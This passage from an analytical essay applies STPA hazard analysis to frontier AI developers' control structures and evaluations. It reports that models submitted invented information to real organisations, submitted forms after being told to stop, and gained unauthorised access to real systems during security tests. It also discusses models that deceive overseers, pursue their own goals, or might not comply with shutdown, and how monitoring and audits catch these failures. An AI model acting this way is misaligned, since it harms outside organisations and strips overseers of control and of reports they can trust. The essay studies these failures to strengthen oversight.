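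An analyst could derive two constraints from the table. A model under test must not submit invented information to a real organisation, and if it does, staff must find out in time to withdraw it. The second constraint needs a time limit that starts when the model acts. A reporting limit that starts when the company discovers the incident can shorten the nine days between discovery and reporting, but not the 72 days before discovery.

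Anthropic ended the test and added a validation step for future ones. It also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The cut-off enforces the first constraint, and new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions help enforce both constraints. The tools blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them, but the company already knew about those cases, so the tests give little evidence of how well the tools would handle new kinds of mistakes.

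Forbidding form submissions would not have been enough. Search Engine Journal describes another evaluation in which the same model was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times, because its process model of the website wrongly included one more confirmation page. A clearer instruction would not have corrected that error.

This reading benefits from hindsight and can't prove that an analysis in June would have prevented the incident. But the analysts would only have had to ask when it would be unsafe for the model to press "submit", without having to imagine a murder inquiry.

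### Models that act strategically

The most serious objection to using STPA on frontier AI is that a capable model might exploit a scenario the analysts missed, and they can never be sure that their list is complete. A faulty switch at Warsaw could have misled the A320's software, but it could not have chosen the moment when a false reading would do most damage, as a capable model might. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that models in test scenarios sometimes pursued motives of their own against a user's instructions. If analysts find nine out of ten ways for an accident to happen, they have probably removed much of the danger, but they may barely hinder an opponent who can look for the tenth.

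Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA was always meant for systems that contain people, who can also deceive their supervisors. A chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. Their table includes a model that has different goals from the ones its designers intended and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. They concede that the speed and scale of deception by an AI may be different in kind.

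Many constraints do not depend on the model's motives. Carlucci and colleagues require that people can see critical monitoring data that automated software has not filtered, and that the system under evaluation has no influence on the evaluation. Both constraints help whether the model is mistaken or deceptive. A company can use STPA to find where it relies on a model's own account of its work. To learn whether its safeguards would stop a determined model, it needs tests in which someone plays the attacker, as in Walsh and colleagues' drone exercise.

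Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their framework would be useful for systems much more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one may help designers see that they should not build the system. That would work if the attempt exposed a necessary control that nobody can provide. But designers can easily draw an arrow from a safety team to a model and label it "shut down" without knowing whether the model would comply, and the diagram could give them false confidence.

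### A system that changes with each release

A frontier developer can replace its main model several times a year. One pattern Carlucci and colleagues found with FRAM is that a replacement can suddenly leave the company with monitoring set up for the old model. Such frequent changes could also make a hazard analysis wrong within months.

Much of the analysis would still hold for a new model, though, because the control structure changes more slowly than the model does. For example, it is unsafe for the safety team to shut down an agent too late, whichever model the agent runs on. The assumptions behind the safeguards would go out of date, such as how fast the agent works, how long it runs unattended, and how much of its output people can review. A company could record these assumptions next to the scenarios that depend on them and recheck them before each release, which would take far less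 work than a new analysis.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest measurements a company could track to detect gradual changes between releases. These include the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of AI-written code compared with the reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The measurements would show whether the controllers' beliefs are still true, as the map feedback does in Google's redesigned road-closure software.

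Companies can also change the standards themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between risk reports. The threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that can "significantly help" people who would misuse it, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. If a company measures its safeguards against a threshold, raising the threshold can make the safeguards look sufficient when neither they nor the model has changed, though the company may have good reasons to refine a definition as it learns more. If the company used STPA to trace every threshold to the hazards and losses behind it, a reviewer could see which protections a new wording had relaxed.

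### What outsiders can see

Most published analyses of frontier developers come from people outside the companies. Carlucci and colleagues had worried that public information would be too limited, but they found enough to build a plausible control structure and identify meaningful hazards. They could not tell whether a controller that seemed to be missing was absent or just unpublished. Outsiders can therefore raise good questions, but they need someone inside the company to answer them.

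Companies have reasons not to answer, since disclosure can put them at the same disadvantage as in aviation, and details of monitoring could help attackers. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies give summary figures to the public and full operational data to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor could be a national AI safety institute or a contractor.

A recent case suggests that outside access can improve a company's own feedback. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company found three of the incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August its staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, when they found the fourth incident, from January,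 in a set that the search had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its staff noticed the missing set because they were preparing the material for somebody else, though they might have noticed it later anyway. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that METR has signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently.

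Other forms of access exist but have gone unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported in September 2026 that it had not done so. On a diagram of Anthropic's control structure, the audit would be feedback that the trust could request but had not requested.
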